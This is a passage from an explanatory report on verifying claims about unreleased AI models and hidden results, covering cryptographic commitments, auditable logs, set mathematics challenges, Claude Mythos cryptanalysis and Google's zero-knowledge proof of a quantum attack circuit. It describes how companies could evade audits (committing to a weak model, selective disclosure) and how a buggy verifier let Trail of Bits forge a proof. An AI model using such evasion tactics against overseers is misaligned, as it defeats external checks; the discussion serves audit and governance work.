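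Harack thinks today's enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on them against a determined effort by the United States or China. For such cases he suggests that a company's hardware publish commitments while it trains or runs a model. The company would later bring the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the commitments, run the agreed checks and release only the results.

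This could also help prove facts about a model's training, such as whether the data contained material on weapons. The hardware would have to make the commitments during training, since a company that made them afterwards could leave out whatever it liked. Harack expects a complete system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

### Finding out who is ahead

A company that thinks a rival is slightly ahead may cut corners on safety to catch up, and it may be wrong about the rival. The two companies could compare progress without disclosing it. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* traces this kind of problem to Andrew Yao, who asked in 1982 how two millionaires could learn which of them is richer without revealing their wealth.

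Suppose companies A and B each have a whole-number score from 1 to 200 on an agreed test, and B wants to know whether A is more than 10% ahead. A prepares 200 locked boxes, numbered 1 to 200, and puts "yes" in each box if A's score is more than 1.1 times the box's number, and "no" otherwise. B then opens the box that matches its own score. B can open only one box, and A does not see which. If A's score is 120, boxes 1 to 109 contain "yes" and the rest contain "no", so if B's score is 100, it opens box 100 and reads "yes". Cryptographers can do the same thing with encrypted messages, using a technique called oblivious transfer. The companies then swap roles so that A can ask about B.

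Each answer reveals very little. If B had read "no", A might have been 5% ahead, level or far behind. But B could cheat by opening boxes that do not match its score. Each answer would then roughly halve the range of A's possible scores, so B would know A's score almost exactly after about eight comparisons. The companies should therefore commit to their scores in advance, compare them rarely and prove that each score came from a real model.

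No such proof would show that a company had entered its best model. A company that enters a weak model learns little from hearing that it is behind, so it has some reason to be honest. It might still enter a weak model to make its rival complacent. The two companies also need a scale on which percentages make sense. A 10% lead in computing power has a clear meaning, but a 10% higher test score may represent a tiny improvement or a huge one.

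Even an honest comparison could have bad effects, because a company that learned it was just behind might do less safety work. One that learned it had a comfortable lead could do more. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, which models such competition mathematically, also finds opposing effects. It concludes that public knowledge of capabilities can make everyone better off when the helpful effect is stronger. A yes-or-no comparison reveals much less than the public knowledge in that model, so the result may not carry over.

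### Logs that a company cannot rewrite

After an accident, investigators will want to know what a company's models and staff did, but the company controls the records. It could make later tampering detectable by regularly publishing commitments to a private log. If the company linked the entries as Haber and Stornetta linked their timestamps, a commitment to the latest entry would fix the whole log up to that point. After an accident, the company would open the relevant entries and give a zero-knowledge proof that they belonged to the committed log and that it had only added to the log since the commitment.

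In one version of this proposal, the company signs and publishes a commitment every 50 milliseconds, whether or not anything has happened. The fixed schedule hides how many tasks its AI agents carry out. If the company published one commitment per task instead, rivals could count them and learn how much work it had handed over to AI. A drop at weekends might also show how much the agents depended on human staff. The fixed schedule would produce about 1.7 million commitments a day, but at 32 bytes each they would take up only about 55 MB, plus the signatures. Publishing once an hour would be simpler, but would give the company up to an hour to alter an entry before it became fixed.

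Like any sealed text, the log could be false from the start, and staff could run an experiment on computers the log did not cover. Investigators can guard against selective disclosure by naming the period they want to see, which at least makes a refusal visible.

### Stronger models and weak tests

*auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* distinguishes a positive commitment, which is proof that a claimed activity is taking place, from a negative one, which is proof that nothing else is. FlashProve, enclaves and committed logs all provide the positive kind, so a company can still commit to a weak model, honestly prove its harmless test score and keep a stronger model on other computers.

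The choice of test leaves a similar gap. A proof that a hidden model answered only 20 of 100 biology questions correctly does not establish that the model would be unable to help an amateur make a weapon, or that it answered as well as it could. More secure cryptography would not help with either problem, because the proof is already correct about the model and test the two sides chose.

Accounting for a company's chips could help a regulator check that the company is not secretly training a new model. Razzaq reports that Anthropic suggests using FlashProve to confirm that hardware is answering requests, which would support limits on the pace of AI development. If the proofs accounted for nearly all the work a set of chips could do, the chips would have little capacity left for secret training. This works only for chips that the regulator knows about.

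The other option is to combine these tools with an examiner who has access to the whole company. The examiner could choose a question, such as whether the company is training its models on their written reasoning, and set up an enclave that releases a single yes or no each week. The examiner would return periodically to check that the enclave was still receiving the company's real data and to look for questions nobody had thought to ask.

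## Solving set problems to show what an unreleased model can do, 2025 and 2026

A company can show what an unreleased model can do by giving it hard problems and publishing the solutions, much as Tartaglia showed his skill with cubic equations. The method needs no special hardware or cryptography. It can provide strong evidence, because a weak model is very unlikely to solve a hard enough problem and a sceptic can check the solution without trusting the company.

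The method also reveals less than it did for Tartaglia, whose exact answers gave away much of his rule. A proof of a theorem reveals almost nothing about how a company trained the model that wrote it, although rivals still learn that a model can do such things. How much a sceptic should conclude depends on who chose the problems, how many the model tried, how much help it had and who checked the results.

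### The 2025 Olympiad

Unreleased models from Google and OpenAI achieved gold-level scores at the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, settling Yudkowsky and Christiano's bet. The contest's organisers chose the problems, so neither company could pick ones that suited its model. Contestants have two days to solve six problems. Each solution is a proof that can run to several pages, according to Scientific American, so a lucky guess earns very little.

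Grok 4, a public model from xAI, scored only 11.9%, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, while the two unreleased models scored 83%. This suggests that a company without some new ability would probably have failed.

Rivals learned more from the announcements than from the solutions. In a post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that the company's model thought for hours, while earlier ones had taken seconds or minutes. Google disclosed that it had given its model more thinking time, a set of good solutions to earlier problems and general hints about Olympiad questions. These details would have helped a competitor decide what to try next.

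### Ten unpublished questions

Olympiad problems are meant for talented teenagers, so success at them is limited evidence about research. In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions that had come up in their own mathematical work. They had answered each one with a proof of roughly five pages or less. They had never put the answers online or presented them in a talk, so a model could not simply look them up, and a company could not have trained it on them.

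The examiners also committed to their answers by posting them in encrypted form, to be released on 13 February, about a week after the questions appeared. This made it hard for them to change an answer after seeing the AI systems' work, or to borrow a proof for a question they had never solved. A hash would have bound them more firmly, because some common ciphers let a cheat prepare one encrypted file that decrypts to different texts under different keys. But the mathematicians took no money from AI companies and had little reason to try this.

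The questions were less well protected than the answers. The group had tried about twenty candidate questions on Google's and OpenAI's public models. It understood that Google would keep the conversations for three days and OpenAI for thirty. It had turned off the setting that lets the companies train on them, but could not check what happened to the data.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten questions while still training it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the model solved two questions at first and, in the company's estimation, at least three more as training went on. OpenAI had also thought its answer to the second question was probably right, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary.

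OpenAI published its attempts at midnight in California, at the end of 13 February. The examiners had released their answers that day, so the publication date alone does not rule out copying. Copying is unlikely, though, because somebody with the answers should have got more than about five out of ten right. A company can remove this doubt by posting a hash of its solutions before the official answers appear.

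It is harder to judge how much the staff helped. They sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts commented. For some questions they chose the best of a few attempts. If a model solves a problem on 20% of attempts, an expert who can recognise a correct proof will find at least one among five attempts 67% of the time, so the score partly measures the expert's skill. OpenAI acknowledged that its process was less clean than a controlled evaluation.

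Others also tried the questions, and the AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*. But the organisers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to check, and in some cases they struggled to tell how much of the work people had done.

### A stricter second round

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a second round in which the organisers fixed most of these weaknesses. They ran every system themselves between 28 May and 1 June, on rented computers they controlled. Each system received ten new problems at once and had 24 hours to answer them without further human input. Entrants had to agree in advance that the organisers could publish all the output, logs and code on 10 June, so nobody could withdraw a bad result.

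Thirty mathematicians then graded the solutions as they would papers for a journal. They did not know which system had written each solution, because the organisers had replaced the systems' names with animal names. At least two specialists read each solution and gave it one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or rejection. The first two grades counted as a pass.

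Three of the four systems were harnesses, programs that put questions to existing models and use further model calls to check or improve the answers. The ranking comes from *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026).

| System | Main model | Place | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, led from ETH Zurich | GPT-5.5 Pro | First, with six problems solved | $3,186 |
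| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | Second | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, from OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | Third | $117 |
| Momus, from Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fourth | About $1,014 |

The ETH figure leaves out one problem that went unanswered because of a technical fault, and faults also spoiled part of Princeton's run. ETH's harness did better than ChatGPT alone but cost about 27 times as much. A company that reports only a score can therefore make a model look better by spending more on each question.

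Between them, the systems solved seven of the ten problems. None made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. One solved a problem about randomly disturbed equations using a new approach that impressed the referees.

Before the test, each person who set a problem also wrote a statement about how new the solution was, how it worked and how hard it would be to find. Richard Schwartz, who had proved a famous conjecture about paper Möbius bands, set a variation on it. He wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own. Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting his published proof. One reused his terminology and labels without citing him. Because Schwartz had stated his standard in advance, readers could see that the systems had solved the problem but had not met his test of originality.

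The score of six out of ten does not mean AI could solve 60% of research problems, because the ten were not a representative sample. Several public models had failed to solve any of them in preliminary tests of up to 30 minutes, and the organisers had discarded two other candidates whose answers followed quickly from published results. Each problem also had to have a human solution of no more than eight pages.

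The June round admitted only models that the public could use, because the organisers wanted everyone to be able to examine them. Castelvecchi notes that this excluded Google's specialised mathematics system Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The February round had included an unreleased model, but without the proper controls used in June. An examiner inside a company could test an unreleased model under proper controls by giving it sealed problems and watching it work.

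### The denominator

A list of successes does not show how often a model succeeds. By the start of August 2026, OpenAI had published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results from an unreleased version of its next major model, Astra. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) later repeated a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would mean a success rate of about 2%.

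OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company said it had given its internal model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model made progress on about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 problems fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or about 6% of the 4,000.

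Readers can interpret a success rate only if they know how hard the problems were. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. The model is unlikely to have become much worse, so the later, lower rate probably means that the problems were harder or that the company spent less on each. A fixed public list of problems makes rates easier to compare. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* presents a set of open problems partly for this purpose and includes mathematicians' opinions of how significant each one is.

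A long, correct proof of an open problem shows that a model can do such work at least once, almost regardless of how many attempts were made. Somebody who seals a thousand forecasts will probably get a few right by luck, but a model with no talent for mathematics will not produce such a proof by luck, even in thousands of attempts. Readers do need the number of attempts to estimate how the model would do on the next problem.

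They also need it to decide how far to trust proofs that nobody has checked carefully. Suppose a model solves 300 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the other 3,700. The company would have 374 apparent solutions, and 74 of them, about a fifth, would be wrong. If the company had given the model only 400 problems, including the same 300, about two of its 302 apparent solutions would be wrong.

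OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised fourteen more. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspected people would find more errors. Few papers were withdrawn, but one day was far too short for anyone to read most of them.

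The release is good evidence that the model, rather than a hidden team of mathematicians, did most of the work, because a company would struggle to hire enough specialists to solve hundreds of open problems across most of mathematics in secret. The release is weaker evidence that the model had little guidance. OpenAI said that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*), but it published the prompts for only ten of them.

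Many mathematicians disliked this way of demonstrating progress. An independent advisory group that OpenAI had helped to assemble asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* acknowledges the group's advice on publication, but the company refused to stop testing, arguing that it needed to keep evaluating its internal models. Without access to the model, researchers can check a proof but cannot investigate how the model found it or why it failed on the other roughly 3,600 problems.

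### Proofs that a computer can check

According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code, and the three that OpenAI withdrew had none. Even with a complete Lean proof, readers must still confirm that the formal theorem matches the original problem. Xena warned in November that nobody had yet done the necessary tests systematically for OpenAI's release.

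That task can take much less work than reading the proof. One of the October papers, which is 199 pages long, proves that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Leech and colleagues found that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a trick.

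Readers also have to trust the program that checks the proof. AI agents found flaws in Lean's checker during 2026, and Lean's creator responded by adding independent checkers that people can run on the same proof (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). A false proof would have to pass all of them. One of the new checkers, con-leche, comes with a proof of its own logical consistency, which Claude wrote under close human supervision.

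In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians rushed to verify it with the new checker, con-leche, according to Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026). The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line. Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, also with Lean versions. This result means that the permanent, a function of a table of numbers, cannot be computed with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications.

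These proofs are about the strongest evidence a company could give of a secret model's ability. Nobody had proved either statement in decades of trying, so a company without an exceptional model would have had almost no chance of producing a proof, and readers can check the proofs themselves. Publishing them reveals the mathematics but not the model. A company that wanted to hide the mathematics too could prove in zero knowledge that it had a valid Lean file.

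### An attack that runs and one that cannot

Codebreaking tests evidence in a similar way, because some attacks are easy to try out and others are not. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced two attacks that the company's staff had developed with the then unreleased Claude Mythos Preview. Each cost about $100,000 in computing.

The first was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. Mythos found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that halves the effective length of its keys. For the smallest version, this cut the expected work of finding a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. An ordinary computer can do that much work, so anyone can create a key, run Anthropic's code and check whether it recovers the secret part. The larger versions remain impractical to attack.

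The second attack was on AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data. AES-128 scrambles a message in ten rounds, and the attack applies only to a version with seven. Anthropic says it is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack. But it still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. At a billion messages a second, that would take about 10¹⁵ years, so nobody can run the attack to see whether it works.

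Someone therefore has to check the AES attack by reasoning through it. Mythos found the attack in a week, but two Anthropic researchers, who were not experts in cryptography, took nearly a month to become confident it was correct. A Lean proof might have helped, but specialists would still have had to confirm that the theorem described the real attack. The attack may be just as sound as the one on HAWK, but a sceptic has to rely on the people who checked it.

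Anthropic also described an early attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of the LEA cipher. The attack recovers a key in under an hour on a desktop computer. Although Mythos had found this attack much more recently, Anthropic was "much more confident" in it because researchers could choose a random key and watch the program find it.

HAWK was not in use, so Anthropic could publish the method safely. With a more dangerous attack, a company could instead ask a sceptic to create a new key and send only the public part, then reply with the secret part. This would show that the company could break the scheme without showing how, though it would still reveal that the scheme was weak. The attack on seven-round AES cannot be demonstrated this way.

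Anthropic also published the messages its researcher sent in the three days before the main idea behind the AES attack emerged. The three substantive messages urged Claude to keep looking for something original but offered no cryptographic ideas. These messages are better evidence of the model's independence than a general statement about limited supervision. But the researcher had also built the software that organised Claude's work, so Claude had some help.

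### A real feat and a wrong conclusion

Even a verified solution can mislead people about how it was found. In September 2026 solvers factored an 896-bit RSA number, which is the product of two large primes. The security of RSA encryption depends on even larger numbers of this kind being hard to factor. Anyone could multiply the two factors and confirm almost instantly that they were correct. But the inference that the solvers had a new algorithm was wrong, because they had succeeded by coordinating a large amount of computing power.

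A rough calculation shows why the inference was weak. In 2020 a team factored an 829-bit number with about 2,700 core-years of computing, meaning the work of 2,700 processor cores for a year. The usual formula for the cost of the best known method is

exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))

where n is the number to factor. By this formula, an 896-bit number needs about seven times as much work as an 829-bit one, or roughly 18,000 core-years. A group with 200,000 cores could in principle finish in about five weeks. The likelihood ratio in favour of a new algorithm was therefore small, since a well-equipped group could have done the same without one.

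A 2,048-bit number would have been a far better test. By the same formula, factoring it would take more than 100 billion times as much computation as factoring the 829-bit number, which is more than any coordinated effort could supply. A challenge meant to demonstrate a new method has to be too hard to solve by spending more money and time on existing methods.

### A measure the company chose itself

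In November 2026 OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, a record of its models' pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is

−ln p

A probability of 50% gives a loss of about 0.69, and 60% gives about 0.51. OpenAI averaged this loss over a body of its own code.

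The record showed how fast OpenAI was progressing without revealing its methods. METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from a model's size, data and computing power, would suggest a slowdown. A list of solved problems could not have shown this change as directly, because a problem is either solved or not, while loss changes a little with each improvement.

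But METR's calculation is only as reliable as the record OpenAI supplied. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement because the models and the code are private. Since the code is private, the models are less likely to have seen it elsewhere during training, but readers also cannot tell whether it is typical of other text or whether it became easier to predict as AI wrote more of it. OpenAI could also decide whether to publish after seeing the record.

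A company could make such a record more convincing by publishing a hash of the test text in advance and letting an examiner inspect the text and measure each new model's loss on it. The examiner could also choose secret text and test the models on that. If the loss fell just as fast on the secret text, the acceleration would probably not be due to OpenAI's choice of text.

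## Google's zero-knowledge proof of a hidden quantum circuit, March to June 2026

On 30 March 2026, researchers at Google announced an attack on encryption that needs a quantum computer far larger than any in existence. Sceptics can test some attacks by creating a new key and checking whether the attack recovers it, but nobody could run this one. The researchers kept their method secret and published a zero-knowledge proof about the part that needs the most computing resources. Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing researcher, wrote that he had never seen a new mathematical result announced this way (Aaronson, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*).

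People, not an AI model, devised the attack, but an AI company whose model found something similar would have the same choice about what to publish. Within about two weeks, a security company forged a better-looking proof, and within about two months, a French researcher published a circuit that nearly matched the secret one.

### A cheaper attack for a future machine

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin and Ethereum payments and much of internet traffic. Each user has a private key, a secret whole number k, and a public key, the result of adding a fixed point on a curve to itself k times. An ordinary computer can easily calculate the public key from k, but cannot feasibly recover k from the public key. In 1994 Peter Shor found an algorithm that would let a large enough quantum computer do so.

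The size of the quantum computer needed for an attack depends on the circuit, the sequence of elementary operations that the machine carries out. Cryptographers usually give two measurements of a circuit. The number of logical qubits, or error-corrected quantum bits, determines how big the machine must be. The number of Toffoli gates, which are particularly resource-intensive operations, largely determines how long the attack takes.

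In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) announced two versions of the attack. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. Of the earlier designs, the one with the fewest Toffoli gates needed about 200 million, and roughly twice as many qubits as the new versions.

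Error correction uses many physical qubits to make each logical qubit. Google estimated that either version would run on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the earlier estimate. A fast machine would need 18 to 23 minutes to find a key, or 9 to 12 if it had already done the half of the work that is the same for every key. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to find the payer's key and redirect the money before the payment went through.

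### Why Google neither published nor stayed silent

Google's team had previously published in full its attacks on RSA, another widely used system. Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who found the new improvement, expected to publish in full again, but he recalls in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) that this time he met objections. He thought a quantum computer capable of the attack was unlikely within the next few years, but gave it a chance of more than 10%. If one did arrive that soon, some companies would still be using vulnerable cryptography, and a published circuit might help attackers more than defenders.

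Security researchers usually tell a product's maker about a flaw, allow a few months for a fix and then publish. Replacing elliptic-curve cryptography will take much longer. Some assets may never be safe, because nobody can move them to a new system. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoins are both vulnerable and dormant, many probably because their owners have lost the keys. Google therefore had no obvious date after which publication would be harmless.

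Silence was also risky, since people who overestimated the size of the machine needed for an attack might put off replacing their cryptography. Google also did not want to issue a warning without evidence, because a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence and even a false claim that somebody can break it could do damage. Gidney describes the zero-knowledge proof as a compromise that would tell defenders what computing resources an attack requires without giving attackers the circuit. Babbush and Neven (2026) announced the proof in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*. They said that Google had consulted the US government, and they urged other research teams to do the same.

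### A hidden circuit as the input

No ordinary computer can simulate the whole attack, because it depends on interference between an enormous number of possibilities. Most of the attack's computation is in a subroutine that adds two points on the curve. A quantum computer would run this subroutine on many inputs at once, but an ordinary computer can run it on one input at a time and check the answer.

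Google wrote a program to do this inside a zkVM, the kind of software that proves a program ran correctly on a hidden input. Here the hidden input was the circuit for adding points. The program did four things:

1. It computed a hash of the circuit, for publication with the proof.
2. It used the circuit's own data to generate 9,024 pseudo-random test inputs.
3. It ran the circuit on every input and stopped if any answer was wrong.
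4. It counted the qubits, the total operations and the average number of Toffoli gates, and checked that each was within a stated limit.

The run took billions of processor steps. Google published one short proof for each version of the circuit.

One of Aaronson's readers asked how anyone could know that the published hash belonged to the circuit Google had described. Gidney replied that the program computes the hash from the same circuit it tests. The hash therefore also works as a commitment. If Google ever publishes the circuit, readers can check that it is the one the program tested in 2026.

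Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that the proof revealed some features of the design, such as that it adds points in groups using precomputed tables. They considered this disclosure harmless because other recent designs use the same technique.

### What 9,024 tests can establish

If a circuit gave the wrong answer on 1% of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be

0.99⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹³¹

or about 4 in 10⁴⁰. The tests are much weaker against rare errors. A circuit that was wrong on 0.1% of inputs would pass about once in 8,300 attempts, and one that was wrong on 0.01% would pass 41% of the time.

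A prover can also make many attempts in private. The test inputs depend on the exact contents of the circuit, so adding two operations that cancel each other out produces a new set of inputs without changing what the circuit does. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes how entrants in a later public contest could search for a favourable set this way. The contest's format allowed 2⁴⁸ variations, enough to get a circuit with an error rate of about 0.37% through the tests. Hiding an error rate of 1% would take more than 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is infeasible. Google therefore designed its proof to show that the circuit is right on at least 99% of inputs, but not that it is always right.

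Even a much longer test cannot prove that a circuit is always right. In *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026), Long, Pender and colleagues tested one repaired circuit on 100,000 fresh inputs and found no errors, but they could still construct valid inputs that exceeded the circuit's design limits.

An attacker does not need a perfect circuit. According to Babbush and colleagues, if 1% of the points are wrong, Shor's algorithm fails at most 1% of the time. But the full attack uses 28 additions, and Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* objected that Google had not shown explicitly how errors would build up across them. If each addition independently went wrong in 1% of cases, about 25% of cases would contain at least one error. The attack would be less reliable, but an attacker with enough time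 could run it again.

### From one addition to the whole attack

The zero-knowledge proof covers a single addition. Google calculated the cost of the whole attack from a formula that follows from published methods:

total Toffoli gates = 28 × (A + 3 × 2¹⁶)

A is the number of Toffoli gates in one addition, and looking up values in the tables takes another 3 × 2¹⁶, or 196,608. The attack handles two 256-bit numbers 16 bits at a time, which would take 32 additions, but known shortcuts reduce this to 28. The attack also needs 16 more qubits than a single addition.

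| | Version with fewer qubits | Version with fewer gates |
|---|---|---|
| Proved limits for one addition | 1,175 qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli gates | 1,425 qubits, 2.1 million Toffoli gates |
| Calculated for the whole attack | 1,191 qubits, 81 million Toffoli gates | 1,441 qubits, 64 million Toffoli gates |
| Announced limits for the whole attack | 1,200 qubits, 90 million Toffoli gates | 1,450 qubits, 70 million Toffoli gates |

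Experts can check the calculation, since every step is in the published literature. The estimates of 500,000 physical qubits and a runtime of a few minutes are less certain, because they assume that a machine of that size will have error rates that engineers have so far achieved only on small ones. No proof about a circuit can confirm that assumption.

Symbolic Software, a firm that audits cryptographic software, called the paper a strong signal but not conclusive evidence. It still advised clients to design new systems to resist quantum computers, because acting too late could expose private keys and years of recorded messages, while acting too early would waste some engineering effort. The firm also worried that less trustworthy groups might follow the paper's example and use a similar proof to avoid showing their work.

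Google's proof itself relies on elliptic curves, so a large enough quantum computer could forge one like it. A copy with a reliable timestamp from 2026 would still be good evidence once such machines exist, because nobody could have forged it that way in 2026.

### A false proof that the verifier accepted

About two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof for a circuit that apparently beat both of Google's. The proof listed 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million total operations and no Toffoli gates. Google's original verification code accepted it, as Trail of Bits explains in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*.

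The last figure is impossible because adding points on a curve requires multiplication, and a circuit without Toffoli gates or their equivalents can flip, copy and swap bits but cannot multiply numbers. The forged circuit actually used about 6 million Toffoli gates, more than twice as many as either of Google's circuits, and it was not a valid quantum circuit.

Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits had found bugs in the program that tested the circuit. The program did not properly check that its hidden input was well formed, so it could fail to count Toffoli gates in a malformed circuit. It also allowed a circuit to erase information, which the reversible operations of a quantum circuit cannot do. Even with these bugs to exploit, Ryan's first working circuit needed 1,288 qubits, and he had to find a more compact method of division to get below Google's 1,175.

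The zkVM had correctly proved that the program ran and reported those figures, but the program itself contained a mistake. Proving each step takes a lot of computation, so programmers have a reason to leave out safety checks that run millions of times. Trail of Bits presumed that Google had left out checks for this reason.

Ryan's proof was obviously forged because it claimed zero Toffoli gates. A fraudster could have claimed 1.8 million instead, and cryptographers might have taken the proof for a real advance. Before the bugs came to light, the chance that a bluffer could produce such a proof was therefore the chance that somebody would find the bugs and be willing to exploit them, which is far higher than 2⁻¹³¹. A dishonest prover who writes the testing program is best placed to exploit bugs, because they can put them there deliberately. There is no sign that Google did this, but a verifier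 should prefer a program that someone else has written or at least examined.

Google fixed the program and published new proofs. In a note on the revised paper of 15 April, Babbush and colleagues wrote that it "patches software bug enabling exploit against ZKP soundness". Trail of Bits agreed that the bugs did not affect Google's scientific claims. It also credited Google for releasing well-documented code, without which Ryan could not have found the bugs.

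The circuits' hashes also changed in the revised version, because Google began hashing the circuit files directly instead of a processed form of them. Google says the circuits are the same. Outsiders cannot confirm this without seeing the circuits, although Google could have used another zero-knowledge proof to show that the old and new hashes came from the same circuits.

### The open reproduction

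On 1 June, 63 days after Google's announcement, the French researcher André Schrottenloher published a complete design that needs similar resources. The table gives the resources that *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) reports for one point addition.

| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
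| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

His circuits need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's limits and about 10% fewer Toffoli gates. He released the code so that others could reproduce the result, as had been normal in his field.

The main idea came from *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* (Khattar, Shutty and colleagues, 2025), which members of Google's team had published that October. That paper concerned a different quantum algorithm, but both algorithms depend on a version of Euclid's method for finding common divisors. When used for division, Euclid's method normally tracks four large numbers at once. The 2025 technique splits the work into two passes. The first works on only two of the numbers and records each choice, and the second follows that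 record to update the other two.

To divide by 5 modulo 13, for example, the first pass starts with the pair (13, 5). It swaps, subtracts and halves until it reaches (1, 0), which takes six rounds. The pair then holds no useful information, so the second pass can reuse its space, which saves a lot when each number has 256 bits.

Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher the same day and confirmed that their key ideas matched. He wrote that the team had not expected the secret to last the year, because anybody could work out the method by combining the team's earlier papers. Quantum circuits share many components, such as adders and multipliers, so to protect the method Google would also have had to keep its work on other algorithms secret.

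The open design gave defenders better evidence than the proof had. Researchers could read the design, test it on new inputs and look for improvements. Ivezic (2026) pointed out in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* that security teams no longer had to rely on a claim they could not inspect. The reproduction also makes it very likely that Google's original claim was true, since a second researcher's circuit needed almost the same resources.

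A public contest to improve such circuits had opened in late May, with more than a hundred participants and their AI agents. Its organisers checked entries with the program Google had built for its proof, according to EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google’s Hidden Shor Optimization*. Long and colleagues report that by 26 July the best entry needed 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million Toffoli gates. That circuit solved a slightly easier problem, in which one of the two points was known in advance. A version adapted for the real attack needed 1,162 qubits and about 1.7 million Toffoli gates, both still below Google's limits.

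### What the announcement told rivals

Aaronson had predicted in April that other groups might soon find a smaller circuit once they knew that one existed. One of his readers recalled that in 2017 somebody worked out an undisclosed attack on a conventional encryption algorithm within a week of the attack's announcement.

Researchers avoid many problems because they could spend months looking for a solution that does not exist. If a specialist sees a 10% chance that a circuit half the usual size is possible, and a 50% chance of finding it if it is, the search has a 5% chance of success. A convincing proof that the circuit exists raises that to 50%, which makes the search much more attractive. Arrow's second inventor had a similar advantage when he heard that a heat-resistant metal was possible. A zero-knowledge proof can help rivals more than a rumour would, because it convinces them, like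 everyone else, that the circuit exists.

Publishing exact resource counts reveals more than the fact that a better circuit exists. Ryan calculated that matching Google's 1,175 qubits left him room for about 2.6 numbers of 256 bits each during the division. One established method would need another 512 qubits to make that division reversible, so Google must have either found a way to avoid this or used a different method. A rival could therefore tell which part of the circuit to work on. The figures also gave rivals a target, since someone who had reached 1,500 qubits would know that fewer were possible.

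Google could have revealed less by proving looser limits, because the prover chooses the limits and the program only checks that the circuit's resource use is below them. A company planning to replace its cryptography would probably make the same decision whether the attack needed 1,200 logical qubits or "fewer than 2,000", but a rival would learn much less from the second figure.

It is hard to say how much the announcement hastened the reproduction. The 2025 paper had been public for about five months without anyone publishing a similar circuit, and after the announcement Schrottenloher produced one in two months. But he had already been working on quantum attacks on elliptic curves, so he might have made the connection anyway.

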